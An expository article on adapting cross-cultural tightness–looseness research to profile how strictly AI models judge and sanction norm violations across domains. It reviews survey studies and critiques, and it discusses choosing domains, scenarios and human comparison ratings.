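# Profiling the normative tightness of AI models across social domains

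## Tightness, looseness and what they mean for an AI model

Social scientists compare societies by their tightness–looseness, a concept psychologists developed to explain differences between nations. A tight society has strong norms and punishes people harshly for breaking them, while a loose society has weaker norms and tolerates more deviation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give advice and judge conduct for people in many of those nations, so we can also ask how strict a given model is, and about what.

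### Norms, sanctions and metanorms

A norm is a shared standard of what behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. Most people would think it wrong to talk loudly in a library, but nobody would notice it at a party. The norm therefore applies to the combination of behaviour and situation.

A sanction is any response that expresses disapproval of a norm violation. For the loud talker in the library, it might be a low rating on a survey form, a stare, a request to keep it down, a complaint to the librarian or a fine. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) also counts approval as a sanction, and points out that a sanction need not reach its target. For example, a reader who grumbles to a neighbour about the noise tells the neighbour what the rule is, even if the talker never hears of it.

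A metanorm is a norm about how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. Most library users would accept a whispered request for quiet but would be taken aback if somebody bellowed it across the room. Bellowing enforces the norm of quiet but breaks a norm about how to enforce it. Like other norms, metanorms vary from place to place. According to Leibo and colleagues, patterns of sanctioning are themselves conventions, which people reproduce mainly because others do.

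Tightness is the strength of norms together with the severity of sanctions for breaking them, and looseness is the opposite. The two parts don't always go together. In a town where everyone agrees that libraries are for silence but nobody would say so to a stranger, the norm is strong but the sanction is weak.

### From Pelto to the 33-nation study

Anthropologists had been calling societies tight or loose for about thirty years, using varying criteria, when Pertti Pelto tried to systematize the distinction in 1968. *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness* (Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand, 2015) describes his method. Pelto began with 30 societies and dropped criteria that seemed too vague, such as whether a society easily tolerates deviant behaviour. He kept concrete features of the social order: whether a community owned its economic resources in common, whether kin groups acted as single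 bodies, and how religious and civil authority formed a hierarchy. He then used ethnographic reports to rank 21 societies. The Hutterites, a communal Christian group, were among the tightest, and the !Kung of southern Africa and the Skolt Sámi of Finland were among the loosest. Pelto suspected that dense settlement and dependence on crops made societies tighter, since people who farm together have to coordinate.

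Gelfand, Nishii and Raver (2006) restored tolerance of deviance, which Pelto had dropped, to the definition of tightness. *On the Nature and Importance of Cultural Tightness-Looseness* defines tightness by the number and clarity of norms and by how strongly people sanction deviance. Gelfand and colleagues objected that cross-cultural psychology explained nearly everything by values, which are internal, whereas tightness is an external constraint. Someone who sees no harm in talking in a library may still whisper because of how others would react. Tightness also differs from collectivism. Gelfand and colleagues class Brazil as collectivist and loose, and Germany as individualist and tight.

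Five years later, *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) reported answers that 6,823 people in 33 nations had given between 2000 and 2003. About half were university students and the rest were adults in various occupations, so the national samples were not representative. Participants used a six-point scale to rate their agreement with six statements about their country. One is "People in this country almost always comply with social norms", and another, the only one that mentions a sanction, is "In this country, if someone acts in an inappropriate way, others will strongly disapprove". The other four concern how many norms there are, how clear the expectations are, how much people agree about what is appropriate and, scored in reverse, how free people are to behave as they like.

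The team corrected for some people's habit of agreeing with everything by measuring each answer against the respondent's average across the survey. The resulting national scores run from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1. Although nationality accounted for only 13 per cent of the variance in individual answers, the national means had a reliability of .97, because individual differences largely average out across some 200 people per nation.

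The same people also rated 12 behaviours (such as arguing, laughing, kissing and reading a newspaper) in each of 15 situations (such as a bank, a funeral, a bus and one's own bedroom). For each of the 180 pairs, such as having a conversation in the library, they rated how appropriate the behaviour was in that setting, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The average of a situation's 12 ratings measures its situational constraint. A lower average means that fewer behaviours are acceptable there, so the situation is more constrained. Averaging across the 15 situations gives a figure for the nation. In the American sample, the library was the fourth most constrained situation, after the job interview, the funeral and the classroom, and the party was twelfth.

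Realo and colleagues compared two of the nations, Estonia and Greece, in more detail, using 15 behaviours instead of 12. In the library, the average rating was 3.42 among Estonians and 2.43 among Greeks, a gap of about one point on the six-point scale, and talking was one of the behaviours on which the two samples differed most. At a party, the averages were 4.20 and 3.97, and on a city sidewalk there was no significant difference. Greece was stricter overall, but the size of the difference varied greatly by setting.

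Nations that scored as tight on the six statements also tended to have more constrained situations, with a correlation of .55. Each measure accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in the other, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

Gelfand proposed that nations differ in tightness because strong norms and the punishment of deviance help a population coordinate under threat. With national wealth held constant, tighter nations had more food deprivation (r = .52), greater vulnerability to natural disasters (.47) and more territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (.41). The correlation with population density in the year 1500 was higher (.77) but is based on only 11 nations. These are correlations across thirty-odd nations at most, and according to the study, the influences probably run in both directions.

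### What does not carry over to a model

In this theory, tightness is a property of a group, so even a very strict person would not be called tight. The main evidence that the national scores were meaningful was that people within a nation described it similarly. A language model does not belong to a comparable group. If it gave nearly the same answer to a question asked two hundred times, this would show that one system is consistent, not that a population shares a standard.

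A model's strictness comes from the text it learned from, which was written by people living under norms, and from the decisions of the company that trained it, rather than from a history of invasions or failed harvests. Leibo and colleagues call an AI's working sense of what is appropriate "a deliberate design choice". Developers often hire people to rate a model's answers during training, but the result may not reflect the raters' own norms, because they may be applying the developer's rubric whether or not they agree with it. A developer can also change a model's conduct later, with further training or with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). A strictness score therefore applies to a particular version of a model under particular instructions, and it can go out of date much faster than a nation's.

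A model's tightness score is harder to check than a nation's. Gelfand could compare the six-item scale with evidence from outside the survey. Tighter nations had more accurate public clocks and fewer left-handed writers, and their people found acts ranging from fare-dodging to divorce harder to justify. There is no such societal evidence for a model, so its score can only be compared with how people rate the same scenarios and how the model behaves on other tasks.

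A chatbot also has no peers who hold it to a common standard, although users can complain about it and its developer can retrain it. People in a library keep their voices down partly because someone might stare, and the 2011 study found that people in nations with more constrained situations described themselves as more cautious and better at controlling their impulses. AI systems could come to have peers of their own. Leibo and colleagues consider systems that deal mostly with other machines, which might sanction one another by cutting off data, computing power or network connections.

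A person can see whether they are in a library, but a chatbot usually has only the text someone has typed, so test writers have to describe the setting. If a scenario leaves it out, the results reflect both how strictly the model judges and what it assumes about the setting.

Only part of the concept of tightness applies to an AI model, but that part can be measured. A model can rate a behaviour in a given situation as more or less acceptable, and it can choose a harsher or milder response. "Strictness" is a plainer word for this, and a single system can be strict without belonging to a society.

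### Judging, estimating and acting

The 2011 questionnaire used six statements to have participants describe their country and a grid to collect their own judgment of each behaviour. The two are connected for human participants because they live in the country they are describing. A model doesn't live in any country, so describing a country and judging behaviours are separate tasks for it.

A model's default judgment is its answer to a question that names no country or culture, such as "How acceptable is it to talk loudly in a library?" This question has no correct answer, so the model's answer can only be compared with those of people or other models. Its named-society estimate is its answer to a question about how people in a particular society would judge or react, such as "How would people in Greece rate talking loudly in a library?" That is a question of fact, and a good survey can show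 that the model is wrong.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) examined models' predictions about societies separately from their default judgments. They had four models predict the average rating of 150 everyday scenarios in each of 90 societies, and compared the predictions with the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), a survey whose grid of behaviours and situations resembles the one from 2011. They then obtained default judgments by giving the models the same scenarios without naming a society. In three of the four models, these judgments were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States, so a default judgment is not necessarily a neutral average of the world.

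The third thing to measure is what a model does when it can sanction someone itself. Leibo and colleagues count a refusal or a mild rebuke to a user as a sanction, so chatbots already do this in a small way. A model that moderates a forum can impose stronger sanctions, such as deleting posts or banning people. Metanorms matter here because the model has to determine whether responding is its role at all, and which response fits the offence.

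The three can diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model runs a library's help desk. When no country is named, it rates loud talk in the reading room 1 out of 6, the strictest possible rating. Asked how Estonians would rate it, the model answers 4, which is more lenient than the 3 found in a survey of Estonians. When a visitor reports a noisy table, the model sends a friendly reminder, although it could record a formal warning or suspend someone's library card. An examiner would therefore judge the model strict from its rating but lenient from its action. A second model might rate the same behaviour 3 but suspend the card. Both models might rate loud talk at a party 6, so a test using only party scenarios would not distinguish them.

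Research on people also gives reason for caution about inferring behaviour from ratings. Realo and colleagues placed observers in Tallinn and Athens to count what people did in eight kinds of public setting, in 20-minute sessions. Within each country, the behaviours that people rated as more appropriate were generally the ones that observers saw more often. Between the countries, ratings differed significantly in 13 of 15 situations, but observed behaviour differed in only two of eight, and one of those was the city sidewalk, where the ratings had agreed. With only one or two sessions per setting, the study could easily have missed real differences, and the observers counted ordinary behaviour rather than sanctions. Still, people's ratings are weak evidence of what they will do, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's ratings more.

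All of these examples come from a single domain, public courtesy. A domain is a group of related behaviours or settings, and others include sexuality, work and civic honesty (paying the fare, declaring one's income). One number would be enough to describe a model that was equally strict in every domain, but an average would misrepresent a model that was severe about sex and lenient about tax. Describing that model would take a tightness profile, which is a set of strictness scores, one for each domain. For each of the default judgment, the named-society estimate and the model's own sanctioning, an examiner has to test whether strictness stays stable when the question is reworded or repeated, and whether it is the same in every domain.

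## Whether tightness is one quantity or many

To measure a model's strictness, researchers must first decide whether to use one score or several. A single score is easy to report and makes models easy to rank, and most research on nations has used one. Evidence from human societies gives some support for a single score and several reasons to doubt it.

### The case for one score

A single score is useful if it predicts something outside the survey that produced it. Callaghan (2026), in *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, compared COVID-19 cases and deaths across countries before vaccines were available. Countries that scored as tighter on Gelfand's six statements consistently had fewer of both. Scientific output had no robust protective association once Callaghan controlled for tightness, income and other national differences. These correlations suggest that the six statements measure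 something real, though they can't show that strict norms kept people safe.

Countries' average answers to the six statements also tend to be correlated. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports an internal consistency of .80 across national averages, where 1 would mean that the statements were perfectly correlated.

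However, answers to different statements can correlate without measuring a single thing. *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge to the validity of the cultural tightness-looseness measure* (Treviño, Egri and colleagues, 2021) examined answers from business professionals, schoolteachers and college students in China, Mexico, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the United States. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether one underlying quantity could produce the correlations among the answers. Across those 18 groups, the analysis did not support a single dimension. This is compatible with the .80, because answers may correlate when averaged over whole countries even if individuals treat the statements as being about different things.

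### Why Sweden seems tighter than the United States

In a global survey, people described Sweden as fairly tight, although it has a reputation for being very permissive about sex and gender roles. Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-specific tightness*, tried to explain why people perceive Sweden as tighter than the United States. They asked about the tightness of both countries in six domains other than sexual relations and gender roles. Sweden came out tighter specifically in norms about how people may talk about other groups and norms about considerate behaviour in public.

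The team then checked whether these two domains could explain the difference in overall tightness. They used a mediation analysis, which measures how much the gap between the countries shrinks when the domain scores are held constant. The gap shrank but did not disappear (partial mediation). People who call Sweden tight seem to be thinking partly of insulting remarks and inconsiderate behaviour in public, and not so much of sex. The rest of the gap might come from domains outside the six, or from a general reputation for orderliness.

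The same thing could happen in a test of AI models, except that whoever writes the test would choose which norms count. A questionnaire about trains and queues would probably rank Sweden as stricter than the United States, and one about premarital sex would probably reverse the order. Both questionnaires would be valid, but calling either result "tightness" would hide that it depends on which norms were chosen.

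Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions*, apply the idea of domains to industries. In their account, a country contains regions, which contain industries, and each can be tighter or looser than its surroundings. In China, for example, film and social media face stricter regulation than e-commerce. They use this idea to explain why, across 32 countries and territories between 1993 and 2022, the tighter ones used more industrial robots, even though earlier research had linked tightness to less innovation. They propose that when most industries are strict, inventive people take advantage of the few that are not. But they inferred that robotics is a loose industry from its light regulation and did not measure its norms. The robot figures are consistent with loose domains inside tight countries, but they are weaker evidence than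 the Swedish comparison.

### Inferring tightness from agreement

All the national scores so far rely on people's impressions of a country. Uz (2015), in *The index of cultural tightness and looseness among 68 countries*, looked instead at how much people's own answers differ. If strong norms and sanctions make people more alike, answers in a tight society should cluster together. Uz measured the spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an answer and the average.

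Uz built three indexes. The domain-specific index uses the spread of answers within a particular domain, the domain-general index uses the spread across domains, and the combination index uses both. The combination index was the most valid, which suggests that each spread contains some information the other lacks.

Agreement differs from strictness, though. Suppose people in two towns rate how justifiable it is to dodge a bus fare, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Everyone in the first town answers 8, while in the second, half answer 1 and half answer 3. The standard deviation is 0 in the first town and 1 in the second, so the first town counts as tighter, even though its residents think dodging the fare is usually justifiable.

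Alfano and Ercolano (2023), in *Measuring Tight and Loose Cultures across NUTS-2 Regions*, discuss two further problems with standard deviations. People in some cultures may favour the ends of a scale more than people in others, which changes the spread even if their opinions are the same. The standard deviation also treats all steps on a scale as equal, when the difference between "never justified" and the next answer up may matter more than a step in the middle. Alfano and Ercolano therefore used a measure of spread that needs only the order of the answers:

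1 − l² = [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂) + … + Fₖ₋₁(1 − Fₖ₋₁)] ÷ [(k − 1)/4]

Here k is the number of possible answers, and each F is the share of people who chose that answer or a lower one. If everyone gives the same answer, every F is 0 or 1 and the result is 0. If half the people choose the lowest answer and half the highest, every F is one half and the result is 1. If people split evenly among four possible answers, the result is 0.83. The choice of formula can change how regions rank. Sicily, Sardinia and Galicia each moved to a different tenth of the regional ranking when Alfano and Ercolano switched from standard deviations to this measure.

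They also split looseness in two, using questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of attitudes. Horizontal looseness is the spread of opinion on how justifiable 14 kinds of behaviour are, and vertical looseness is the spread of opinion on four systems of government. Uz's domain-general index matched horizontal looseness better than vertical. So even when tightness means only agreement, people may agree about how their neighbours should behave but not about how the state should be run.

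This kind of index is of little use for testing a single model, but it shows why a test has to record how severe the answers are as well as how consistent.

### Which reactions people accept

The main source on what people think of different sanctions is the 57-country study by Eriksson and colleagues. The team surveyed 22,863 people, most of them students, about ten scenarios. One is an animation in which someone depletes a shared resource. Four describe people doing ordinary things in the wrong place: listening to music on headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the movies. The last five describe possible overreactions, such as a man getting physically aggressive with someone who has insulted his mother.

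Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 5. They used the same scale to rate four responses to it: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding the person in future and doing nothing. The team used the ratings of two of the overreaction scenarios to find out what people thought of physical confrontation.

Some of the results were nearly universal. The worse people thought a behaviour was, the more acceptable they found it to make an angry remark, gossip about the person or avoid them, and the less acceptable they found it to do nothing. The acceptability of angry remarks depended most on how bad people thought the behaviour was, and the acceptability of avoidance depended on it least.

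But the response with the highest average rating varied by country. It was doing nothing in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In Thailand, avoidance was the most acceptable of the sanctions. The violations were all fairly minor, so doing nothing may not be as popular a response to serious offences.

The team then scored each country's metanorm about each response, adjusting for how inappropriate people there had found the behaviour. Without that adjustment, a country whose people were shocked by singing in a library might look punitive in general. A test of AI models needs the same adjustment, since a model may recommend a harsh response because it rates the act as very inappropriate or because it tends to recommend harsh responses whatever the act.

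The country scores were fairly consistent across different kinds of violation. Scores based only on the shared-resource scenario correlated with the main scores at .92 for gossip, .79 for angry remarks and .66 for avoidance. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the shared-resource scenario is one of the five used to compute the main scores. Still, people seem to apply similar rules about sanctions to someone who takes too much of a shared resource and someone who sings in the wrong place.

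Countries were not consistent in this way across different kinds of sanction. Those more accepting of physical confrontation also tended to be more accepting of avoidance (r = .56) but less accepting of gossip (r = −.72), and acceptance of confrontation was almost unrelated to acceptance of angry remarks (r = .14). The team had adjusted every participant's ratings to have the same average, which artificially lowers such correlations, but that would not explain strong correlations in both directions.

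Scores on the six tightness statements correlated with acceptance of physical confrontation (.50) and of avoidance (.37), but hardly at all with acceptance of angry remarks (−.05) or gossip (−.16). So people in tight countries tend to approve more of some sanctions but not others. If we added up a model's willingness to scold, gossip, shun and fine people, two models with the same total could treat an offender very differently.

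In the study, metanorms varied little with the kind of violation, which supports a single score, but they varied a lot with the kind of sanction, which undermines it. None of the scenarios involved sexual conduct or cheating on taxes, so we don't know whether the consistency across violations extends to them.

### The challenge from Minkov and colleagues

Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues (2025), in *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness*, doubt that the six statements measure a society's tightness at all. They think people who describe their compatriots in general terms tend to repeat stereotypes about their own nation. Using the latest data from Eriksson, Gelfand and their collaborators, they found answers to some of the statements were uncorrelated with what people in the same countries reported about themselves. They also argue that respondents in different societies have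 different concepts in mind when they answer.

Minkov and colleagues found few of the connections that the theory predicts. The main presumed causes of tightness did not predict the tightness scores, and the scores had little or no relation to the main presumed consequences, including how often people report various reactions to inappropriate behaviour. This last result and the .50 correlation between tightness and acceptance of physical confrontation could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the correlation concerns what people find appropriate rather than what they report doing.

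In the 57-country study, even acceptance of physical confrontation correlated less strongly with tightness than with power distance (acceptance of unequal power; .69), median income (−.67) and individualism (−.61). This fits another of the critics' arguments, that much of tightness could be folded into individualism–collectivism, the extent to which people put their own goals ahead of the group's. But the two scales share only about a fifth of their variance, based on the correlations of .44 and .47 (in absolute value) cited in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the variance in tightness might reflect a distinct property of societies or the stereotypes that Minkov and colleagues suspect.

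The critics agree with the Swedish study that a society can be tight in one domain and loose in another. They think the society's position on individualism–collectivism largely determines which domains are tight and which are loose.

Gelfand and Eriksson do not appear to have published a reply. The nearest thing to one is the main report on the GSEN survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which a journal accepted the day after the critique appeared online. The GSEN team write that looseness "is not uniform" and depends on the moral concern that a behaviour raises. They therefore agree with the critics about domains, but they do not defend the six statements. GSEN's ratings are less open to the complaint about stereotypes, because participants judged behaviours instead of describing their compatriots.

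### Do people in tight nations respond more to norms?

If people in tight nations pay closer attention to norms, telling them what others think should influence them more. Acierno and colleagues tested this prediction on 16,089 people in 42 countries, using messages about climate change. One message said that more and more people were concerned and taking action. Another said that most people were reducing their carbon footprints and invited the reader to join in. For the third, participants guessed how many people in their country regarded climate change as a global emergency, and then saw the real figure. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

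The team measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a number-sorting task that paid for trees to be planted. Three messages and four outcomes gave 12 tests of whether tightness changed a message's effect. The message worked better in tighter countries in one test and in looser countries in two, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. In all 12 tests, the data were between 3 and 85 times as likely if tightness made no difference as if it did. The prediction also failed when the team used Uz's index instead of the six statements.

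This counts against the theory, but the test was limited. Averaged across all countries, none of the messages increased belief in climate change, and one reduced effort on the tree-planting task, so there was little effect for tightness to amplify. The messages also contained little about disapproval. Tightness theory is mainly about injunctive norms (what people should do), while the messages mixed these with descriptive norms (what people do). A message on another topic, or one that made others' disapproval clear, might have had a different result.

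A model that judges rule-breakers harshly won't necessarily be quick to adopt the norms its instructions describe, so an examiner should test separately how it responds to information about norms.

### Profiles of values

One alternative to a single score is a profile of cultural values. Geert Hofstede's framework scores countries on dimensions such as individualism, power distance and indulgence. GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership, has nine dimensions, including assertiveness, future orientation and gender egalitarianism, and groups 62 societies into ten clusters such as Nordic Europe and Confucian Asia. As Callaghan points out, both frameworks are meant to summarize human values as a whole, whereas tightness theory is about norms.

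*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) used the GLOBE clusters to test 17 language models. It collected 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life. For each dilemma, an OpenAI model wrote ten one-sentence answers, one to suit each cluster, without mentioning the culture. Human reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its cluster. The 17 models then chose the answers they preferred, and the order of the answers varied so that no cluster gained from its position.

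The Nordic answers received 20.2 per cent of the models' choices, compared with the 10 per cent each cluster would have received if the models had chosen at random. Every model chose the Nordic answers more often than those of any other cluster, with shares ranging from 16.1 per cent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Answers written for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa each received less than 6 per cent. The percentages may differ for newer models. Because a model wrote the answers, a "Nordic" answer is what that model produced as Nordic advice, not a survey result.

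This doesn't show that the models are loose. People see Sweden, a Nordic country, as permissive about sex but fairly tight overall. More importantly, the models were choosing advice, not judging someone who had broken a norm. CCD-Bench would give the same score to two models that advise couples to share the housework equally, even if one had no criticism for a couple who don't and the other told them they should be ashamed.

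Among nations, some value scores help predict attitudes to sanctions. Power distance was strongly related to acceptance of physical confrontation in the 57-country study. Indulgence was only weakly related (−.21), even though Hofstede defines its opposite, restraint, partly in terms of "strict social norms". These correlations are among human societies, so a model's values may not predict how it punishes.

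*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that you can't reliably guess a model's culture from either the country where it was built or the language of the conversation. The team compared GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, with ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and used the two companies' image generators for drawing tasks. They chose eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, and ran each one 100 times for every combination of developer and language.

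In one task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Americans tend to pair the seagull with the dog, because both are animals, while East Asians more often pair it with the sky, where it flies. The American and Chinese models did not reproduce this difference. They differed as people do on some other tasks, but on others the difference was absent or reversed. Hu and colleagues call the result "machine culture", a blend of tendencies that does not match any human society. On some emotion tasks, the models' answers were uniformly positive, which the researchers attribute to training models to be helpful assistants.

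One of the eight tasks did involve a broken norm. The model had to rate ten possible reasons why an employee kept arriving late for work. The ratings show how the model explains lateness, but not how bad it thinks lateness is or whether it would recommend a warning or dismissal. Cultural values and thinking styles may be worth measuring for other purposes, but an examiner has to ask about broken norms to find out how a model treats people who break them.

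### Profiles of domains and concerns

The other kind of profile divides up the norms themselves, either by domain, as in the Swedish study, or by the concern that a behaviour raises, as the GSEN team did to explain their results. These two methods group norms differently. Kissing at a job interview, for example, belongs to both sexuality and work, but people usually object to it as vulgar.

GSEN's 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Twelve of the behaviours and all the situations come from the 2011 study by Gelfand and colleagues. The new behaviours are resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in a random selection of the scenarios, using a six-point scale. They were not a representative sample, and more than half were students. However, their average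 opinions on matters such as divorce and abortion correlated at .72 with those in representative surveys.

Some participants were also asked what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of the behaviour. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. People in different societies largely agreed. For example, they generally chose inconsiderateness as the main problem with laughing out loud in a library, and lack of sense as the main problem with reading a newspaper at the movies. When the team divided the societies into two halves according to their moral values, the halves' answers correlated at .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lacking sense.

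The concerns also differ in how much they depend on the situation. Whether people call something vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour, so cursing is considered vulgar nearly everywhere. Whether they call it inconsiderate or say it lacks sense depends much more on the setting. A test of vulgarity could therefore use fewer settings than a test of inconsiderateness.

Concerns about vulgarity and inconsiderateness accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in how appropriate people found the 15 behaviours on average. Concerns about inconsiderateness and lacking sense accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how appropriate a given behaviour was from one situation to another. These high figures probably overstate how well the concerns explain appropriateness, because participants could answer that nobody would disapprove, so the number who named a concern is partly a measure of disapproval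 itself.

The team used nine moral dilemmas to explain differences between societies. One asked whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. People who choose disloyalty put protecting individuals ahead of group bonds, which the team calls individualistic morality. National averages ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive overall. In the team's statistical model, the full distance from Ethiopia to Sweden in moral individualism corresponds to a difference in permissiveness of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. The difference was larger for vulgar behaviours and smaller for inconsiderate ones, because individualistic societies are relatively tolerant of vulgarity and relatively hard on people who disturb others.

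These results are compatible with an overall score, because they show a general component of permissiveness and smaller differences that depend on the type of concern. In standardized units, the general effect of individualistic morality was .13, while the adjustments for particular concerns were between .02 and .06. The ranking of the 150 scenarios from least to most appropriate was also similar across societies, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies.

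Changes over time are harder to capture in one number. The team compared their results with Gelfand's data from 2000 to 2003 for 22 societies. Overall, norms had become more permissive by just 0.03 points in twenty years. But crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones by 0.48. Flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 points, and arguing by 0.31. A new version of an AI model could likewise become stricter about some things and more lenient about others while its overall score stayed the same.

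The comparison over time also exposed a weakness in the theory. The team expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable as societies grew more individualistic, but it became less acceptable. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others rather than because it seems impure. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. An examiner can use the three concerns to organize a test but shouldn't rely on them to predict how a model's judgments change.

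GSEN has two other limits as a basis for profiling. The published analysis covers how appropriate people find a behaviour but not how they would punish it, and the team says it is an open question how enforcement varies across everyday behaviours and situations. The scenarios also cover only everyday behaviour, mostly in public places. They include kissing and flirting but not extramarital sex, and bargaining but not bribery.

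### Matching the score to the purpose

An overall score is good enough for ranking models roughly, provided they all answer the same scenarios and the examiner says what those scenarios cover. It is less suitable for tracking a model across versions, since tightening in one domain can cancel out loosening in another.

Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs domain scores. A bus company whose chatbot handles complaints about noise and unpaid fares should look at the model's scores on public courtesy and civic honesty, and can ignore its scores on divorce. A developer who wants to know why a model is strict can sort the same answers by concern. If the model judges swearing, kissing and flirting harshly in every setting, vulgarity is a more likely explanation than strictness about any one setting.

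If the model can act on its judgments, for example by moderating a forum, each type of sanction it can impose needs a separate score. The 57-country study gives a reason not to average warnings, exclusion and harsher penalties into one figure. The examiner should also compare the model's responses to offences it rates as equally bad, to avoid mistaking a severe judgment for a preference for punishment.

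People's ratings of specific scenarios are better than the six general statements for checking how a model represents a particular society. If Minkov and colleagues are right about national stereotypes, a model could reproduce a country's tightness score perfectly just by learning the stereotype. Ratings of singing in a library or arguing on a bus provide a more definite standard to check the model against.

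## Choosing the domains, scenarios and questions

An examiner building a tightness profile has to choose the domains, write scenarios for each, find human answers to compare with the model's, and decide how to word the question. Each choice can change the result, so the examiner should make them all before looking at any model's answers.

### Choosing the domains

One option is to take the domains from a theory, such as moral foundations theory, in which people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, classically care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have already written scenarios for each of these. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* describes a set of 21, and people rate the behaviour in each from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). In a fairness scenario, a boy jumps a queue because his friend works there, and in a purity scenario,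 a morgue employee eats pizza off a corpse.

An examiner who borrows such a set can compare the results with earlier research and is less likely to miss a whole type of violation. But the categories are abstract, and a bus company choosing a chatbot would look for queue-jumping under public courtesy rather than fairness. The list of foundations is also unsettled. For example, this set adds liberty to the classic five and divides care into emotional and physical harm.

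An institution can instead start from the situations its model will face. Suppose a clinic wants a model for its reception desk. The staff could list last month's incidents, such as patients who arrived late, asked about a neighbour's test results or exaggerated their symptoms to be seen sooner, and sort them into punctuality, privacy and honesty. The profile would be directly relevant to the clinic's decision. However, nobody has surveyed people in 90 societies about these incidents, so the clinic would have to collect its own human ratings and couldn't compare its results with anyone else's.

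A third approach groups items by how people answer them. If people who excuse fare-dodging also tend to excuse cheating on taxes, but are no more likely than others to excuse casual sex, then fare-dodging and tax cheating belong in one group and casual sex in another. *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?* (2011) applied this approach to the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people in many countries how justifiable various acts are. Across cultures, the acts fell into two groups, one of dishonest or illegal behaviour and one of personal or sexual matters. This is good evidence for scoring civic honesty and sexuality separately.

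The number of groups depends on the items, though. Lovett, Jordan and Wiltermuth (2012), in *Individual Differences in the Moralization of Everyday Life*, asked people about many everyday infractions and found six main dimensions in their answers. This kind of analysis also can't find a domain that nobody asked about, and it describes how people's answers vary, while models' answers may vary differently. For example, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found that models associate anger, contempt and disgust with one another much more closely than people do.

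An examiner can combine these approaches by choosing domains to suit the institution, labelling each scenario with the moral concern it raises, and checking whether answers within a domain correlate. If a model's answers about adultery are unrelated to its answers about kissing in the park, an average "sexuality" score would mean little, and the examiner should split the domain.

### Writing the scenarios

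One method is a grid like GSEN's, which pairs every behaviour with every situation. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used an American survey with a larger grid of 37 behaviours and 15 situations. The resulting 555 scenarios were too many for one person to rate, so each participant rated ten behaviours in five situations, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

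A grid separates strictness about a behaviour from strictness about a setting. If a model gives laughing in church a low rating, it may be strict about laughing or about behaviour in church generally. Its ratings of laughing on a bus and eating in church would show which.

But a grid produces short phrases that a model can misread. When Eriksson and colleagues compared models with GSEN, they had to explain in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. An error in the template also affects every scenario. Their template left out a space before the description of the behaviour, and they had to repeat part of the data collection to confirm that this had not affected the main findings.

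Some domains don't fit a grid of acts and settings. People can argue or eat almost anywhere, but they evade tax mainly on a tax return. For acts tied to a particular setting, the examiner can instead vary circumstances such as the amount of money, the victim and whether the person has done it before.

Scenarios can also come from real life. Rai and colleagues built NormReact, a set of 450 scenarios, from everyday situations that people had described on Reddit. They used an existing collection that pairs each situation with a rule of thumb, and kept only situations with a negative rule, such as "it is rude". Even so, American raters found only 78 per cent of the scenarios socially inappropriate and 73 per cent morally wrong. An examiner should therefore have people rate every supposed violation, because otherwise a model may seem lenient for accepting something most people don't mind.

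Matching the domains on severity also requires these ratings. Suppose people rate the seriousness of four violations from 0 to 10, and a model recommends a penalty for each on the same scale. The model ignores the domain, and its penalty always equals the seriousness rating.

| Violation | Domain | Seriousness, according to people | Model's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official takes a bribe to award a contract | Civic honesty | 9 | 9 |
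| A passenger rides one stop without paying | Civic honesty | 3 | 3 |
| A mourner shouts insults at the widow during a funeral | Public courtesy | 9 | 9 |
| A passenger talks loudly on the bus | Public courtesy | 3 | 3 |

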